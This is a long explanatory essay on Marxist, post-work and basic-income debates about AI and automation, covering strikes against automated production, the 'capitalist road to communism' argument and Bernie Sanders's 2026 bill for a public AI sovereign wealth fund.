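Mason replies that such barriers can't last, because technology keeps giving people ways round them. This is partly true of AI, since some companies release models that anyone can copy for free. But anyone who copies one still needs chips and electricity to run it. Hatherley also points out that Wikipedia depends on research by academics, most of whom earn a salary. Free goods can exist alongside capitalism for a long time if somebody else pays for the expensive parts of producing or running them.

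Governments can remove barriers faster than technology does. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, negotiated a price of $900 a course for the drug sofosbuvir in 2014. Egyptian firms later made it for much less, and the country has treated more than four million people. Cheap manufacture made this possible, but the government also had to be willing to bargain and pay.

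Food is a harder case for anyone who expects abundance to be shared automatically. The world produces nearly 3,000 calories per person per day, more than enough for everyone, yet about 670 million people went hungry in 2024. War causes some of this hunger, and cheaper food has saved many lives. But many hungry people lack the money to buy enough food, even though feeding them would take only a small share of the world's output.

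### Land, energy and care

Some things stay scarce however good machines become. Robots could build more houses, for example, but not more land in central London. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on things that machines can make and $1,500 on rent and energy. If automation makes the first group 90 per cent cheaper, the monthly bill drops from $2,500 to $1,600. This is a large gain for anyone with a wage, but someone who has lost theirs still can't pay the bill.

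Bastani's answer on energy is fairly strong, because the Earth receives more energy from the sun in two hours than people use in a year, but collecting it takes panels, cables and land. Hatherley complained that neither Mason nor Srnicek and Williams had explained where their robots would come from or where the materials would be mined. Computing power is limited too, so Benanav's point that someone has to choose between projects would apply even if each AI answer cost a fraction of a cent.

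Bach adds that scarcity and abundance are relative to what people want, and that companies work hard to make people want more. A society could meet every need its members had in 2026 and still seem poor by the standards of 2050. Advertising would encourage these rising wants under capitalism, but communism would not necessarily prevent them.

Hatherley thinks that Srnicek and Williams gave too little attention to care work, much of which is hard to imagine automating. Robots might lift a frail patient or change the sheets, but many patients want a person to keep them company. Even housework that machines can help with has not always taken less time. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, despite the spread of washing machines and vacuum cleaners. People began to wash clothes more often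 and expect cleaner homes. Srnicek and Helen Hester later took up this problem in *After Work* (2023), which looks at how to reduce work at home as well as in paid jobs.

As Workers' Liberty explains, Aaron Benanav starts from a world in which everyone lives with dignity, rather than from full automation, and then asks what technical changes that world would need. People would decide together how to share the remaining drudgery. He thinks full automation can look like a dream or a nightmare because "it has no innate association with human dignity". His approach still requires a society that is willing to share, but it doesn't depend on automating jobs such as nursing.

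### Has the economy reached a tipping point?

In *Post-Work Politics*, Paul Thompson argues that the two tipping points post-work writers describe are not real. Thompson, an emeritus professor of employment studies at the University of Stirling, wrote before language models came into wide use.

The first supposed tipping point is that capitalism is running out of profitable business models. Of the world's 50 largest companies by revenue, Thompson found that 16 were in finance, nine in energy or mining and seven in cars. Only two of the technology giants, Apple and Amazon, were on the list, and only four of the 50 had falling revenue. He also argued that monopolies are part of the prevailing economic trend rather than outdated firms resisting it.

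The second is that most jobs are about to disappear. Thompson replied that machines replace tasks, not whole jobs, and that low-margin businesses such as warehouses and hotels have little reason to buy expensive robots. He expected health care, social care and cleaning to keep creating work. He also complained that endless repetition had turned claims about what machines *might* do into claims about what they *will* do.

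His first argument has held up well. Technology companies are far more valuable now, but their size supports his view that monopoly is a normal part of capitalism. His second argument has held up less well, since Amazon, which runs some of the world's largest warehouses, had put more than a million robots to work by 2025. The distinction between tasks and jobs also protects fewer people than it seems to. If AI takes over 60 per cent of the tasks of ten people who each work 40 hours a week, it does not fully replace any of them, but the remaining 160 hours of work are enough for only four full-time jobs.

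Thompson called basic income a solution to crises that do not exist. He accepted that people might also want one so that they would not be forced to work for a wage, but doubted that they could persuade voters. Better AI weakens the first objection but does not answer the second.

### Depending on the state

In *A World Beyond Work?*, the British-based sociologists Dinerstein and Pitts call the combination of automation and basic income the "post-work prospectus" and worry that it relies on a benevolent state. Its supporters had hoped that Jeremy Corbyn in Britain or Bernie Sanders in the United States would carry it out, but both lost, while governments elsewhere were becoming more authoritarian.

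A worker whose employer dismisses her for joining a protest can look for another employer. If everyone lived on a government payment instead of a wage, a government could threaten to stop paying people who opposed it, and they would have nowhere else to turn for an income.

Dinerstein and Pitts put more hope in cooperatives, community farms and social movements, such as those that grew up in Argentina after the 2001 economic crisis. They admit that these may not survive under a hostile state. This is a serious weakness, since a community farm can't tax a data centre or break a patent. The danger they describe is a reason to limit a government's power over the payments rather than to avoid the state, for instance by making the payments a constitutional right.

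Dinerstein and Pitts also observe that some post-work writers have since become less confident that technology will bring about the future they want. This, in their view, brings back the question of who will fight for that future and how they will organise.

### A strike against machines

A strike works because production stops without the strikers. Suppose a company loses $1 million on each day that a strike stops all production, and the strikers want a pay rise that would cost it $20 million. Leaving aside the wages it saves, the company loses less by giving in if it expects the strike to last more than 20 days. If machines can keep some of the production going, the company loses less each day, so the strikers have to hold out longer.

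| Production that continues during the strike | Company's loss per day | Days before giving in is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 20 |
| 50% | $500,000 | 40 |
| 90% | $100,000 | 200 |
| All | $0 | Never |

Strikers with two months' savings could win in the second case but not in the third. In the last case there are no workers who could strike. This undermines the five-step argument, because its first step removes the people who would have had the strongest means of forcing the fifth.

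In PESA Agora's *AIMarx as Neo-Autonomist Research Programme*, Peters warns that robots could make the strike obsolete. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that owners want AI partly to reduce the power of the working class. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes a similar concern from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that democracy's balance of power depends on ordinary people having "leverage through creating economic value" and that things become "kind of scary" without it.

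In *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, Grigera accepts that employers use AI to tighten their control over workers but rejects the assumption that this erodes resistance. A 1998 strike at General Motors gives his view some support. About 9,200 workers walked out at two parts plants in Flint, Michigan, and because the company kept so few parts in stock, the strike shut down almost all of its North American production. Partial automation can likewise make the remaining workers more powerful.

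But the fewer they are, the cheaper it is to buy them off. If 100 technicians could stop the company in the example, the company could pay each of them an extra $200,000 a year for the same $20 million. The technicians would be rich, and everyone else would have gained nothing. So Grigera's objection, though strong for a half-automated economy, is weak for one that needs almost no workers.

### What power would people have left?

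Companies' need for customers may give people without jobs little leverage. Suppose the government taxes an owner $100 and gives it to people who spend it all on the owner's goods. The owner gets the $100 back, but has used up perhaps $40 of energy and materials to make those goods. Without the tax, the owner would have kept both the money and the materials. As Kalecki's equation shows, owners can also earn profits by selling to one another. But some owners might support a basic income out of self-interest, since a supermarket chain gains from cheques that chip makers pay for.

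Votes are a better source of power. Retired people can't strike, yet governments in rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national output on their pensions. This shows that people who produce nothing for an employer can still win a large income. But today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one themselves. In a fully automated economy, the taxpayers would be a small group of owners with no such expectation and a lot of money to spend on politics.

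AI might also influence what people vote for. *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (Villarreal, 2023), an essay in Cosmonaut, presents this as one of the main dangers. Nicolas Villarreal starts from the French philosopher Louis Althusser's idea that schools, churches and the media teach people who they are and what their place is. A company or government that controlled a chatbot used by millions could do this automatically. He proposes that workers have their own AI, much as the socialist parties of the early twentieth century had their own newspapers and clubs.

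When voting has failed, people have sometimes turned to force. Crowds brought down governments in Petrograd in 1917 and Tehran in 1979 largely because soldiers stopped obeying orders. Armed robots would have no friends or relatives in the crowd. Engineers might refuse to build them or rebels might hack them, but an owner class that no longer needed human workers or soldiers would have less reason to compromise than any ruling class before it.

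Some countries already get most of their income from oil or gas, which few of their own people work to produce. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s under a president who had taken power in a coup in 1979, and most people stayed poor. Kuwait and Qatar provide generously for their citizens, which suggests that rulers may prefer to buy consent. But migrants with few rights do most of the work there, and citizens have limited power over their rulers. Norway already had strong unions and free elections when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and has saved much of the money in a public fund.

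A country that lives on oil still needs teachers, police and farmers, so the comparison with full automation is inexact. But it suggests that people who have power before the wealth arrives are much more likely to share in it.

### Organising before the jobs go

Villarreal returned to AI in October 2026, after three years of rapid progress. *Marxism in the Age of AI* (Villarreal, 2026) argues that language models are on track to lead to AGI, which he expects by 2040, and that its arrival will bring "a new phase of class struggle". He accepts that there is an AI bubble but criticises left-wing writers who dismiss AGI as marketing. He quotes a 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1* that predicted progress would stall, and cites AI's mathematical results and break-ins to real computer systems since then as evidence that progress continued.

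Villarreal is right that this sort of scepticism is no longer a safe basis for political strategy. Socialists who assume that AI can't replace many workers have little reason to hurry. But if he is right about AGI, workers have a limited time to use the power that comes from being needed.

His 2023 essay describes what might happen otherwise. Villarreal imagines machines that can do any job a person can, without sleep. If such a machine does an hour of work for $4 of electricity and wear, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that. He thinks wages would fall while food and rent stayed expensive. The fear is reasonable for rent but less convincing for food, since machines that can do any human job could also farm. Like Marx, he credits shorter working hours to class struggle rather than new technology. He also fears that some owners would begin to dream of a "bourgeoisie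 without a proletariat", a world with owners and no workers, and that this dream could shape right-wing politics even if such a world never came about.

In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that it is hard to organise in time because AI eliminates jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as workers with common interests. Programmers have rarely joined unions, and the first certified union at a major American technology company dates from 2022. One engineer told Natali's friend, apparently with pride, that he had become "more like an AI manager". Natali thinks such people tend to recognise that they are workers only after they have lost their jobs, when they have a motive to organise but much less power.

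Young people have already lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI and may never get a job where they could join a union. Unions that want to reach them would need to recruit outside the workplace.

Nuno Teles gives a less dramatic reason for acting early. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), he suggests that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, while employers use it to make work less skilled and hold down pay. He wants workers to fight now for public control of AI, which he thinks could then help to end drudgery. This advice makes sense whether or not AGI is close, because workers still have the strength to win if Teles is right about jobs, and may soon lose it if Villarreal is right about AGI.

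The transition to socialism may therefore have to come before full automation. Bastani would object that earlier revolutions took place in countries too poor to abolish scarcity. Marx and Engels likewise thought that common ownership without highly developed industry would only make poverty general. But these are arguments against distributing goods by need too early. A rich country could change who owns its machines while workers are still needed, and extend free distribution later as goods become cheaper.

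In 1976 Sweden's main union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner for large companies to issue new shares each year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to union-controlled funds. If a company's profits were 10 per cent of its share value, the new shares would add 2 per cent a year, and the funds would own half the company after 35 years. Employers campaigned fiercely against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished it less than ten years later. About 80 per cent of Swedish workers belonged to a union at the time, so even a very well organised working class can fail to win ownership. A working class that waited until employers no longer needed its labour would have a much smaller chance.

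## Can a basic income lead from capitalism to communism without socialism?

Under private ownership, a basic income could bring about some of what Marx meant by communism, but only if owners kept investing while a growing share of their income went to everyone else. Whether owners would do so is the main dispute about *A Capitalist Road to Communism* (1986), by the Dutch political theorist Robert van der Veen and the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. They thought a basic income could take the place of socialism, whereas the post-work writers of the 2010s treated it as one demand among several.

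### Five steps past socialism

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1947–2019) was one of their first critics. Wright, in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*, quotes their definitions of socialism and communism, which follow Marx. Their argument has five steps:

1. **Communism means distribution by need.** At a minimum, society meets everyone's basic needs, and a person's share does not depend on how much work they do.
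2. **A basic income is distribution of this kind.** If the grant is large enough to live on, it meets both conditions for part of what society produces. The rest still goes to wages and profits.
3. **The grant's share of income can grow.** As productivity rises, a society can pay out a larger part of its income as grants without letting the grant fall below what people need.
4. **Paid work becomes a free choice.** Once the grant is close to average income, a job adds very little to what people can buy, so those who still do it must want to.
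5. **Society can therefore skip socialism.** None of the first four steps requires workers to own the means of production.

The third step builds on van der Veen's *From contribution to needs* (1984), which describes a society that already has common ownership. In that account, people work fewer hours, consume more, have better jobs and receive more in free grants relative to their pay. Van der Veen assumed only that productivity would grow faster than people's material needs, not that plenty would be limitless. Van Parijs had meanwhile been arguing for a basic income under capitalism, and the 1986 article combined the two ideas.

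### What a tax can pay for

An invented example shows how the third step could work. Suppose a single tax at rate t applies to all income, and people work less as the tax rises, so that income per head is 100(1 – t²). The government pays out everything it collects as a basic income, so

grant = t × 100(1 – t²).

A tax of zero raises nothing, and nobody has a reason to earn if the tax is 100 per cent. The grant is highest, at about 38.5, when the tax is about 58 per cent. Suppose that 38.5 is just enough to live on.

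If productivity then doubles, income per head becomes 200(1 – t²), and society has several options. The hours in the table are based on the assumptions that people would work 40 hours a week without tax and that income is proportional to hours.

| | Tax rate | Hours per week | Income per head | Grant | Other income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before productivity doubles | 58% | 26.7 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 28.2 |
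| Doubled, with a low tax | 20% | 38.4 | 192 | 38.5 | 153.5 |
| Doubled, with the highest grant | 58% | 26.7 | 133 | 77 | 56 |
| Doubled, with a high tax | 88% | 8.7 | 43.5 | 38.5 | 5 |

The capitalist road leads to the 88 per cent tax. At that rate, people receive the same grant as before productivity doubled but work a third as many hours, and their jobs add just 5 to their income.

People would give up a lot of income. With a 20 per cent tax, the same technology would provide the same grant and more than four times the total income. Voters might prefer 30 more free hours a week, but higher productivity does not make them choose free time over goods.

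An average of 8.7 hours a week could also mean that everyone works about one day, or that a fifth of people work full time and the rest don't work. *Post Work Socialism* (2022) defends an older socialist ideal that everyone has a duty to do a share of the necessary work, and criticises much of the left for replacing it with a basic income.

In this example, people produce nothing at a tax of 100 per cent, so the grant can approach the whole of income but never reach it. To complete the transition to communism, people would have to produce things without being paid. Van der Veen and Van Parijs thought they might, because the grant would make work more pleasant.

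### Making bad jobs expensive

Frase (2013), in *Curious Utopias*, explains how a basic income could lead from capitalism to communism without socialism. People who can live without a job will refuse unpleasant work unless it pays well, but will do work they enjoy for very little. Suppose an office cleaner costs $15 an hour and a cleaning machine costs $20. If the basic income pushes the cleaner's wage up to $25, the employer will buy the machine. A music teacher who used to need $30 an hour may accept $10, and might eventually teach for nothing. Machines would end up doing the unpleasant work, and people would do the rest because they want to.

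Frase adds that the grant could then wither away, because machines and volunteers would provide so much for free that people would need little money. He likes this as a utopia but calls it oversimplified, because it leaves out ecological limits and resistance from owners. He also worries that "voluntary" work would often mean unpaid work for women.

The political theorist Joseph Carens, another of the 1986 critics, questioned whether the grant would raise pay for unpleasant jobs. It could lower pay for part-time work, because people whose basic needs are covered can afford to take any job at a low wage.

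In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm. Suppose replacing one worker saves $10,000 and costs ten similar firms $30,000 in sales between them. The firm that replaces the worker loses only $3,000 in sales, so it goes ahead, although the ten firms together are $20,000 worse off. A basic income changes neither the saving nor the lost sales, so in this model it raises living standards without affecting how much firms automate.

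However, the model treats the grant only as extra spending and leaves out the change in wages that van der Veen and Van Parijs relied on. If the cleaner's wage rises, replacing the cleaner saves more money.

AI poses another problem for their theory. They expected machines to take over the worst jobs first, but AI has progressed rapidly in writing, illustration and programming, which many people enjoy. An illustrator with a basic income might accept a third of her old fee and still cost far more than an AI-generated picture. Robots that clean bathrooms are expensive by comparison, so the remaining paid work could become less pleasant on average.

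### Two kinds of machine

Van der Veen returned to the argument with the economist Loek Groot because automation had made an economy without workers more realistic, and because capitalist welfare states had become more unequal and less open to a basic income. *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* (Van der Veen and Groot, 2024) distinguishes capital that complements labour from capital that replaces it. A better drill lets a dentist treat more patients and makes the dentist's time more valuable. A robot dentist would compete with human dentists, who could then charge little more than the robot costs.

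In their model, the basic income rises as technology saves labour. In the baseline simulation, the grant can grow until it is close to average disposable income, so a capitalist transition to communism is economically feasible under the model's assumptions. The result does not show that owners and voters would accept such a transition.

Van der Veen and Groot also consider a scenario that combines new technology with market socialist reforms. Under market socialism, firms compete for customers but workers or the public own much of the capital. They find that these reforms make the transition politically viable "to some extent", depending on who has power over technology.

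In the more promising of two versions of this scenario, labour and automation capital become more productive at similar rates. One advantage is that wages can continue to pay for part of the grant. Suppose instead that a worker and a machine initially cost the same for a given amount of work, but the worker's productivity grows by 1 per cent a year and the machine's by 5 per cent. After 30 years, the machine will produce more than three times as much as the worker. Employers will then pay the worker very little, and the grant will have to come almost entirely from owners.

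They also find that communism does not require an economy without workers. This makes sense, because their definition only requires that people be free to refuse paid work.

The journal version, *Unconditional basic income and the post-labor world* (2025), still has "the capitalist road to communism" in its subtitle, but a road that needs market socialist reforms is no longer purely capitalist. Wright made a similar point in 1986.

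### Can owners stop it?

In *Why something like socialism is necessary*, published alongside the original article, Wright called the purely capitalist road impossible for two reasons. The first is capital flight. Suppose an investment earns 10 per cent a year before tax. If the government takes 88 per cent of profits to pay for the grant, the owner keeps 1.2 per cent. In a country with a 25 per cent tax, the owner would keep 7.5 per cent. As capital moves there, the first country gets poorer. If its income fell by a fifth at every tax rate in the example above, the highest possible grant before productivity doubled would drop from 38.5 to about 31, which is not enough to live on.

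The second reason is political. Even if investment remained profitable, owners could withhold it to bring down a government they feared. Frase mentions a small basic income trial in Namibia, which white landowners opposed fiercely although it cost them little. He suggests they may have been afraid of losing power.

A well-designed tax could answer much of the first objection. Suppose companies can deduct everything they invest from their taxable income, and the tax rate is 88 per cent. A company that invests $100 saves $88 in tax, so it spends only $12 of its own money. If the investment is worth $110 a year later, the company keeps $13.20 after tax, still a 10 per cent return on its $12. This works only if the company has enough other taxable income to deduct the investment from, and it could still avoid the tax by reporting its profits in another country.

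Wright's political objection still applies to such a tax. The tax also makes the government a partner that supplies most of the money, and voters would probably want a say in how companies spend it. This would resemble what Wright called the mixed road, in which the state controls much of investment but firms still pursue profit. He thought the mixed road was economically feasible but politically precarious, and that only a socialist society could keep the grant secure as it grew.

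This last claim assumes that ending capitalist ownership does not have to lead to an authoritarian, bureaucratic state, and that productivity would continue to rise under democratic socialism. Wright stated these assumptions but did not defend them. He wrote that if either is false, the mixed road may be the only feasible one. His objection to the capitalist road does not depend on them, because investors can leave whether or not socialism would work better.

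Capital flight also threatens governments that try to introduce socialism. After France elected a Socialist president in 1981, his government nationalised banks and large companies and raised the minimum wage. Investors moved money abroad, the government had to devalue the franc three times, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. Wright's defenders can reply that a socialist government has to withstand capital flight only until it controls investment, whereas a government on the capitalist road faces the threat every year. But this difference helps a socialist government only if it stays in power long enough to gain that control.

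In 2006 van der Veen and Van Parijs answered a second group of critics in "A Capitalist Road to Global Justice". Investors could not avoid a worldwide tax by moving their money to another country, but no world government exists to collect one.

### A road towards socialism

Wright, one of those 2006 critics, now asked whether a basic income could help bring about socialism instead of replacing it. He judged the basic income by three standards.

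The first was whether it gave workers more power over employers. Wright called a basic income an "inexhaustible strike fund". Someone with $3,000 in savings and monthly expenses of $1,500 can strike for two months. With a grant of $1,500 a month, they could strike for as long as they liked. "Inexhaustible" is an exaggeration, because a strike across the whole economy would also reduce the tax revenue that pays for the grant.

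The second standard was whether people could live without selling their labour power, which a large enough grant would plainly achieve.

The third was whether people had more collective control over the economy. Wright hoped that the grant would support a "social economy" of associations that provide child care, elder care or theatre because people need or want them. Their members could live on the grant, but it would not pay for buildings or equipment, so it would help a theatre group much more than a steelworks.

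Wright assumed that the grant would be enough to live on and would not discourage workers or investors, which set aside his strongest objection of 1986 without answering it. He still expected capitalists to resist. His late essay *The Continuing Relevance of the Marxist Tradition for Transcending Capitalism* proposes eroding capitalism by building democratic and egalitarian ways of producing within it. A basic income would help by giving people time to build these alternatives.

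*From post work to post capitalism* argues almost the opposite of Wright's first point. It claims that a basic income ends labour struggles and leaves capitalism in place, because it replaces a wage that workers can bargain over with a payment that the state controls. Each side seems right about a different stage. A modest grant on top of wages makes it easier to strike, but under the 88 per cent tax in the earlier example, wages hardly matter and people would have to bargain with the government over the grant.

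### Living off other people's work

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected in 1986 that the grant would be unfair. He argued that people who can work should not live off the labour of others, and that most workers would rightly see a basic income as a way for the lazy to exploit the industrious. Socialists object to shareholders on much the same grounds, so his argument is awkward for them.

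Van der Veen (1991), in *Between exploitation and communism*, admits that a basic income benefits people who dislike work as well as people who can't earn much, and that this makes many doubt its morality. Van Parijs's best-known reply, from the 1990s, was that much of what people earn comes from things nobody alive created, such as land and inherited technology, and from good jobs, which not everyone can have.

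Suppose two people jointly inherit a field, and only one wants to farm it. The farmer deserves to be paid for the work, but the other can still fairly ask for half of the rent. This is a good defence of a grant worth as much as the rent, but not of taxing the farmer's work to fund a larger one. The size of the grant it supports therefore depends on how much of a society's income is rent in this sense.

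### Would it be communism?

The economist Alec Nove, another of the original critics, pointed out that Marx's communism has no capitalists, markets, money or wages. A society that pays everyone in cash from taxes on private companies does not fit that description. Van der Veen and Van Parijs claimed only that such a society could achieve what Marx valued in communism.

Kandiyali argues in *Marx, Communism, and Basic Income* that whether a basic income can lead to communism without socialism depends on which of Marx's values one has in mind. If communism means the freedom to live and work as one likes, a basic income is a large step towards it. But it falls short in some ways, because a disabled person with high care costs gets the same grant as everyone else, and people who earn more can still buy more.

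But if communism means fulfilling work that meets other people's needs, Kandiyali thinks a basic income does much less to bring it about. Higher pay for bad jobs does not make them fulfilling, and Marx dismissed higher wages as "better payment for the slave". The grant would let someone leave a dull office job to train as a nurse, but it would also let them watch television all day. It would not change how employers organise the remaining jobs.

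Van der Veen replies that fulfilling work is only one kind of good life. In his 1991 book he separates people's freedom to choose how to live from the development of their abilities, two ideas that Marx treated as one. Someone may reasonably prefer friendship or religious contemplation to developing their talents. He concludes that a just society should give everyone as much real freedom as possible, and that this does not necessarily require common ownership.

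This is persuasive as a view about freedom but less convincing as a reading of Marx, who thought labour itself should become something people want. A basic income that lets people leave alienated work does not change that work for those who stay.

### If machines do the work

Full automation would remove the worry that people will stop working. In the earlier example, income fell as the tax rose because people worked fewer hours. If machines do everything, the grant can take a much larger share without reducing output, as long as owners continue to invest. Elster's objection would also be much weaker, because nobody would be working to fund someone else's leisure. Carens's doubt about wages for unpleasant jobs would no longer matter.

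Automation would strengthen Wright's objection. Wages are fairly easy to tax because most people can't easily move abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that Britain's income tax base will shrink if AI replaces office workers faster than new jobs appear. It concludes that Britain could afford to support the displaced workers only as far as it taxed the profits automation creates. The more a country depends on those profits, the more its government has to fear from owners who threaten to leave, and workers whose labour is no longer needed could not respond by striking.

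Wages might survive longer than this suggests. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that total labour income need not collapse even as the share of tasks that require people shrinks towards zero. If that share halves while better machines double the total pay for each remaining task, labour income stays the same. But a few highly paid specialists could earn most of it, so total labour income is a poor guide to how many people would still have bargaining power.

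Kandiyali's objection would also become stronger in one respect, because people would have fewer ways to be useful to others. Anyone who shares that ideal might prefer a society that stopped short of full automation. Such a society could still be communist, since Van der Veen and Groot find that communism does not require an economy without workers.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that if AI could do all the work, the distribution of income would in the long run depend only on the distribution of capital. It compares a basic income with "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital, so payments would rise automatically as the capital stock grew. People could not sell or accumulate these rights, because otherwise poor families might sell theirs in a bad year and inequality would return. If the scheme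 divided all capital equally, it would produce something like Bastani's luxury communism.

Equal rights to income would not by themselves let people decide what the machines produce. People could decide this if the rights came with votes in the companies, but that would change who owns the country's means of production, a change van der Veen and Van Parijs had hoped to avoid.

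## What do socialist politicians and communist parties want done about AI?

Socialist politicians in the United States and Europe want to give the public a share of AI companies or to restrict what those companies can do. Few of their proposals would put workers in charge. In China, where a communist party governs, private companies build many of the leading models under close state supervision, and people still work for wages.

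### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont who calls himself a democratic socialist, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would give a public fund half of every large American AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* begins by declaring AI "a public resource" that owes its economic value to humanity's collective intelligence, an idea close to Marx's general intellect.

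The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers in them, large AI models or advanced robots. A company with other lines of business, such as Amazon, would have 90 days to separate them. Each AI company would then pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so someone who had owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5 per cent.

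Seven commissioners would vote with the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress. No more than four could belong to the same party, and one would represent labour. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could lawfully put these goals ahead of profit, which company directors normally can't do.

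With half the votes on a company's board, the fund could block a proposal but couldn't pass one without support from another director. Suppose it has five of the ten seats, and the company wants to release a model that failed a safety test. If all five of the fund's directors vote no, the proposal fails on a tie. To make the company spend another $1 billion on safety, they would have to persuade at least one of the other directors.

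Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend this money, and Congress could choose to fund health care or housing instead of sending cheques.

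It is also unclear where the $350 billion would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. AI companies that are still losing money could not pay dividends on that scale for long. The commissioners could choose to sell shares, but the public would then own less than half of each company.

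The fund would keep its half of a company whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for its staff. For every share the company sold to an investor, it would have to give the fund another one free.

| | Fund | Existing private owners | New investors | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | $0 | $200bn | $0 | $200bn |
| After the tax | $100bn | $100bn | $0 | $200bn |
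| After raising $10bn | $105bn | $95bn | $10bn | $210bn |

The existing owners lose $5 billion by raising the money. They break even only if the company can turn the $10 billion into something worth $20 billion. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, which would make them more likely to go bankrupt in a crash.

The Senate referred the bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no further action as of August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to get through a Republican Congress. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Democrats won both houses in November, so Sanders could reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

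### Would public ownership protect the companies?

The best-known attack from the left came six days before Sanders introduced the bill. Evan Blake, in the World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026), called the plan a state bailout that would give Washington a direct interest in propping up the companies' inflated share prices. He noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had met Sanders and offered to support the general idea, objecting only to the 50 per cent figure. Trump was also negotiating a government stake in OpenAI. Blake saw all this as a merger of the capitalist state with the AI monopolies.

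Sanders's bill forbids the commissioners from using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. This only partly answers Blake's objection, because Congress could still rescue one with other money, and voters who had come to rely on the payments might want it to. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, Donald Kimball (2026) similarly warns from the opposite political side that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail.

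Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses. The government would get the shares free, so it would have no investment to lose, but if share prices fell by half, the payment would drop from $1,030 to about $515. Alaska, which Sanders cites as a model, pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. That dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans care a great deal about it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a bigger dividend, then proposed deep cuts to the state university and other public services. A dividend from AI shares could make voters just as protective of AI companies' profits.

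In *An End to AI Competition*, the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, argues that government directors on every board could lead rival companies to coordinate. The bill bans the commissioners from coordinating how competitors behave, but the think tank doubts anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals.

Many socialists would see such coordination as an advantage. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If one company delays a risky model, its rivals may release theirs first, so the fund's directors would do the most good by delaying all the companies' risky models together. The ban on coordination might prevent this, which makes the fund less able to slow AI down than its supporters suggest.

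Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises the more practical problem that an enormous number of companies are involved. The definition of advanced robotics would cover, for example, a firm that makes AI-guided parcel-sorting machines. Its owners would probably argue in court that taking half their company violates the constitutional ban on seizing property without compensation.

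A commission with half the votes could block mass dismissals at the AI companies, so Blake's broader complaint, that public ownership of this kind would do nothing for workers, goes too far. The commission would have much less power over the insurance firms and hospitals that buy the companies' software. Workers would also not elect any of the seven people voting on their behalf, because even the labour commissioner would come from a politician's list.

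### Other owners and shorter hours

In Jacobin in August 2026, the economist Peter Dorman proposed a different owner, the purpose trust. While an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as a dead person's children, a purpose trust holds it for a stated aim that its trustees must pursue. The clothing company Patagonia has worked this way since 2022, when its founder's family gave all the voting shares to a trust meant to protect the company's environmental commitments.

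A purpose trust would protect an AI company from a hostile president better than Sanders's commission, which a president could fill with allies over time. Its trustees would also have no reason to please voters waiting for a cheque. But someone has to write the trust's purpose and choose the first trustees, and the public can't vote the trustees out if they are badly chosen. A trust is also easiest to set up when the owner is willing, as Patagonia's was, while Sanders's tax would not depend on the owners' consent.

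An article in the magazine of the Communist Party USA argues for international rather than national control of AI. Sanders's bill is vulnerable to this criticism because he justifies the fund by saying that AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, yet only Americans would receive the money. Kenyans who labelled OpenAI's data for less than $2 an hour would get nothing. If the fund shared its $350 billion among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $43 a year. That would be fairer by Sanders's own argument, but American voters would be much harder to persuade, and no existing international body could collect the shares.

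Other proposals would give workers more free time without changing ownership. In 2024 Sanders introduced a bill to cut the standard American working week from 40 hours to 32 over four years, with no loss of pay. Employers would have to pay overtime beyond 32 hours. Someone earning $1,000 a week would go from $25 an hour to $31.25, so the employer's labour cost per unit of output would stay the same only if the worker produced 25 per cent more per hour. The bill expired in January 2025 without a vote.

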